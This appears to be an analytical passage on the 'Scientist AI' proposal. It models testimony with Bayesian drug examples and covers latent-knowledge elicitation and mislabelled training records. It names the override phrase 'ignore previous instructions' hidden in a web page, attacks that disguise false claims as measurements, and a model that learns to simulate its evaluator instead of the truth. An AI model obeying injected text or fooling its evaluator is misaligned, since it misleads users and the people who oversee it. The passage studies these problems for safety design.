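The system still needs the probability of a communication act given the state of the world and the kind of speaker, which the models of testimony and of speakers supply. Suppose a new drug has a 0.3 prior probability of working. Its maker has a 0.4 probability of being honest and knowing whether the drug works, and a 0.6 probability of being a promoter who says "it works" 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it does. The maker says that the drug works. An independent regulator, who is right 90 per cent of the time, says that it doesn't.

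| Drug | Maker | Prior | Probability of both reports | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | honest | 0.12 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.03 |
| works | promoter | 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.04 |
| doesn't work | honest | 0.28 | 0 × 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| doesn't work | promoter | 0.42 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.92 |

The unrounded posteriors for the two rows in which the drug works add up to 0.08. The same table also answers questions about what people will say next:

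| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| the drug works | 0.08 |
| the maker is honest | 0.03 |
| the maker's next leaflet says that the drug works | 0.90 |
| a second regulator, as accurate as the first, says that the drug works | 0.16 |

The figure for the leaflet assumes that a promoter decides afresh each time whether to say that the drug works. An honest maker who has said so once will say so again, and a promoter will do so with probability 0.9, so the total is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.9. A system that only predicted text would be right to assign a high probability to another favourable leaflet, but someone deciding whether to take the drug needs the first row. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask questions only in "fact mode", their term for the plain wording reserved for facts, though their reason is to prevent misuse.

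The Predictor gets no label for whether the drug works, so training has to reach that probability indirectly. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero only when every answer matches the posterior. They don't give a formula for it, but they describe training as removing inconsistencies. Suppose the Predictor gives the drug a 0.3 probability of working, and gives the maker's claim a probability of 0.94 if the drug works and 0.54 if it doesn't. It should then give the claim an overall probability of 0.66, and the drug a 0.43 probability of working once the maker has made the claim. If it gives 0.9 instead of 0.43, its answers contradict each other, and training can correct them without anyone running a trial.

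### Choosing a model of the speakers

In general, a speaker's words depend on what she knows and what she wants. If her motive has no connection with the facts, the probability of a communication act is

P(act | world) = Σ P(motive) × P(knowledge | world) × P(act | knowledge, motive)

where the sum covers every combination of motive and knowledge. The example uses the simplest version of this, a source with a reliability of 0.4 and a randomisation parameter of 0.9. An RSA model could replace the last factor, with a utility that includes persuasion or kindness.

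A designer can write these factors by hand or let the system learn them. A hand-written model is easy to inspect, but it fails badly when it leaves out a type of speaker. If the designer of the drug example had forgotten promoters, the maker's claim would have raised the probability that the drug works to 1, and the regulator's denial would not have lowered it. Allowing honest makers to be wrong 2 per cent of the time would help only a little, lowering the probability to 0.70. A hand-written model should therefore include a type for sources that fit none of the others and never give a report a probability of zero.

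Bengio and colleagues let the system learn how speakers behave, as part of its causal models. This suits a dataset with millions of sources of unknown kinds, but errors in the learned models are harder to find. Designers can also combine learned and hand-written parts, as in the experiment that put language models' estimates of kettle prices into RSA equations.

Even a good model of the speaker won't help if the system estimates the wrong claim. Suppose the maker truthfully reports that a trial found a benefit, but ran five trials and chose which one to publish. Each trial has a 0.8 probability of finding a benefit if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. A single trial with a good result would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability that the drug works from 0.3 to 0.77. The best of five has a ratio of only

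(1 − 0.2⁵) / (1 − 0.9⁵) = 2.4

and raises it to 0.51. The paper's rule would add "a trial found a benefit" as a latent variable, which is true and beside the point. The Explainer also has to propose that the drug works and that the maker selected the trial. Exaggeration needs similar treatment, since the price of the 10,000-dollar kettle wasn't the speaker's point.

Dependence between the sources matters most when they agree. If the regulator had also said that the drug works, the probability that it works would have been 0.87, assuming the two reports were independent. If the regulator simply accepts the maker's word half the time, the probability is only 0.56. The source, venue and date on each record help somewhat, because a later statement can't have caused an earlier one, but they don't show who relied on whom. A designer could add a field for the evidence that each source cites, though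 many sources don't cite any.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Suppose the system has records of thousands of drugs, each with one claim from a different maker and one ruling from the regulator, but no trial results. One explanation of these records uses the figures above, with many promoters and an accurate regulator. In a rival explanation, every maker tells the truth, 66 per cent of drugs work, and the regulator is poor, approving only 44 per cent of the drugs that work and 14 per cent of those that don't. The two explanations predict the same share of every combination of reports:

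| Maker says it works | Regulator says it works | Share of drugs, either way | Probability it works, if many makers are promoters | Probability it works, if all makers are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 29% | 0.87 | 1 |
| yes | no | 37% | 0.08 | 1 |
| no | yes | 5% | 0.33 | 0 |
| no | no | 29% | 0.01 | 0 |

More reports of the same kind can't help the system choose between the explanations. If it gave them equal weight at the start, it would still do so after seeing reports on a million drugs. It would then assign a probability of 0.54 to a drug that its maker praised and the regulator rejected.

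A trial of one such drug would probably show which explanation is right. If the first is right, the drug has a 0.92 probability of failing, and a failure would rule out the second. Another independent regulator would also help, because if the two regulators kept agreeing with each other against the makers, it would be hard to argue that the makers were always right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the same difficulty in systems that learn from feedback. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and makes no mistakes during training. A system that learns to predict whether code is correct then scores exactly as well as one that learns to predict what the engineer would say. The two systems differ only later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

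Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference among systems that do equally well in training may produce the second kind of system. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. They say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers.

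Bengio and colleagues answer that their design solves part of the problem. The Predictor has to express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language, and the same words name both the claims people make and the facts. If "the drug works" came to mean "experts would say that the drug works", the Predictor would have to keep this hidden meaning consistent across paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. They expect that this would make its explanations longer and less coherent, and that training would penalise it. But they acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

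In theory, the theorem doesn't apply to the Predictor, because its objective is zero only at the posterior and so differs between the two kinds of system. The difficulty is then to build such an objective and make its words refer to the right things. The rival explanation of the drug records was fully coherent and no longer than the correct one. The reply is therefore most convincing where the dataset contains measurements that experts got wrong, and least convincing where it contains only opinions.

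### Records with the wrong label

Suppose contextualisation wrongly labels the maker's claim as a trial result and records "the drug works" as an observation. The paper's formal model treats every statement in the dataset as true, so it assigns probability 1 to the drug working, and nothing the regulator says can lower that probability.

The error also spreads to the probability that the maker is honest, which becomes 0.43 when it should be 0.03. If the maker then praises another drug with a prior of 0.3, the system gives that drug a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.31.

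Bengio and colleagues recommend checking the data for suspicious observations, and raising uncertainty or declining to answer where safety is at stake. One way to do this is to treat the label as a latent variable. Suppose that 5 per cent of the records labelled as observations that a drug works are really claims by its maker. If the regulator says the drug doesn't work, the probability that the label is right should fall from 0.95 to 0.77, and the probability that the drug works should be 0.79.

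Labels can also disappear after a system has recorded them correctly. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) looks at systems that compress their memories of what they were told and then overstate their confidence to users. Its remedy is to change how the system first records what it was told. In the same way, a program summarising a database of communication acts could easily shorten "the maker said that the drug works" to "the drug works".

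Deliberate attacks are harder to deal with than accidents. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualisation to weaken some of them. If a web page hid the instruction "ignore previous instructions", the system would record that someone wrote those words, and it would treat a planted falsehood only as evidence that its source had said it. However, they don't claim to stop attacks on contextualisation itself. An attacker who understood the design would gain little by publishing more false claims, so they would try to make a false claim look like a measurement.

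### Too many explanations to check

The drug example has only four combinations of drug and maker, but twenty claims and ten sources of two kinds would have more than a billion. To avoid checking them all, the Explainer samples a few sets of latent variables, and the system averages the Predictor's answers for each set.

The sample may leave out an explanation that matters. Suppose the Explainer proposes "honest" and "promoter" in proportion to their probabilities after both reports. All twenty samples would then be "promoter" about half the time, and in those cases the system would put the probability that the drug works at 0.05 instead of 0.08. This error hardly matters for a drug that probably doesn't work, but missing an unlikely explanation could matter a great deal if the question were whether the drug causes a rare but fatal reaction.

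Bengio and colleagues accept that exact inference is impossible and claim accuracy only in the limit of enough data and computation. Short of that limit, they want the system to leave a margin for error and to decline to answer when it is too uncertain. They worry most about answers much more confident than the posterior justifies, such as giving a claim a probability above 0.95 when the true posterior is below 0.9. They prove that such answers become rare with more training, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, and it doesn't show how much training that takes. Even a perfect approximation would be wrong wherever the posterior was wrong, for example because the records were misleading.

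### Whether facts explain what people say

The argument for accuracy depends largely on two assumptions, which Bengio and colleagues say anyone who builds the system should test. One is that the causal models that best explain the records will usually include facts about the world, not only other statements. They argue that people's beliefs generally have causes in the world, and that a single fact can explain statements by many people in many places.

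Suppose ten laboratories all report that a compound is toxic. If each report were an independent coin toss, the probability that all ten would agree on this would be 1 in 1,024. If the compound has an even chance of being toxic and each laboratory is right 90 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.17, about 180 times as high. So a common cause explains the agreement far better than coincidence does.

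But the common cause could be a textbook rather than the compound's toxicity. If there is an even chance that the textbook describes the compound as toxic, and each laboratory repeats the textbook 90 per cent of the time, the probability is again 0.17. To favour toxicity as the explanation, the system needs evidence that the textbook can't explain, such as measurements, or reports by people who never read it. The assumption is therefore plausible for chemistry, where there is plenty of such evidence, but much less plausible for rumours and traditions, where what people say may depend mostly on what others have said.

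The other assumption is that the Predictor will understand plain factual wording in subjects such as politics and everyday life, where it has seen almost nothing but communication acts. Mathematics and the sciences supply many more factual observations. Bengio and colleagues reply that the truth of each claim is always among the latent variables, so the Predictor gets training on factual statements in every subject. They also point out that existing language models generalise well to new sentences. But training on factual statements wouldn't necessarily correct the Predictor's errors. With the drug records that lacked trial results, the Predictor was trained to estimate whether drugs work under both explanations, yet one explanation was wrong about most of the drugs that the regulator rejected.

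The paper proposes several tests. Researchers could ask about the same claim in factual wording and as a communication act, then compare the answers. They could check that paraphrases and translations get the same probability, and try factual questions on subjects where training contained mostly communication acts. The comparisons would be most useful where the right answers are far apart, like the 0.08 for the drug and the 0.90 for the leaflet, and where someone has a trial result that the system hasn't seen.

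Moral claims raise a different objection, because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree on whether a particular person said "torture is wrong", so the system can record the statement without judging whether it is true. They don't promise that the system would discover moral truths, if there are any. Their reply works for recording what people said, but it leaves open how the Predictor should answer if someone asks, in plain factual wording, whether torture is wrong.

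### Why not start from an existing language model

Bengio and colleagues decide against teaching the new format to a trained language model, though this would be much cheaper. Their safety guarantees depend on training with contextualised data, and on enough of it to give factual statements their intended meaning, whereas an existing model has already learned from unlabelled text. Fornasiere and colleagues add that a network with random initial values has no coherent goals, so training only has to avoid creating them. In *Negation Neglect*, models came to treat false documents as true despite explicit warnings, which also suggests that adding labels later may not be enough.

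Still, Bengio and colleagues would count experiments that fine-tune an existing model on contextualised data as evidence about their approach. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) tries a different method. It trains a separate module to edit the gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model, so that the model learns a document's content together with a stated status. The module's training data include about 40,000 generated documents on some 4,000 subjects, and four scenarios from *Negation Neglect*. Two more scenarios are kept back for testing.

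A Predictor built from scratch might be less capable than an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues answer that contextualisation adds information to the text without removing any, so a good enough Predictor could still predict the next word by estimating, for each possible word, the probability that the text continues with it. They haven't tested whether current training methods can produce such a Predictor.

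A fresh start also wouldn't keep language models out of the process altogether, because a language model is probably the only practical tool for rewriting such an enormous amount of text as records. If it mistook an ironic remark for a sincere claim, or a press release for a measurement, the Predictor would be trained on the incorrect record.
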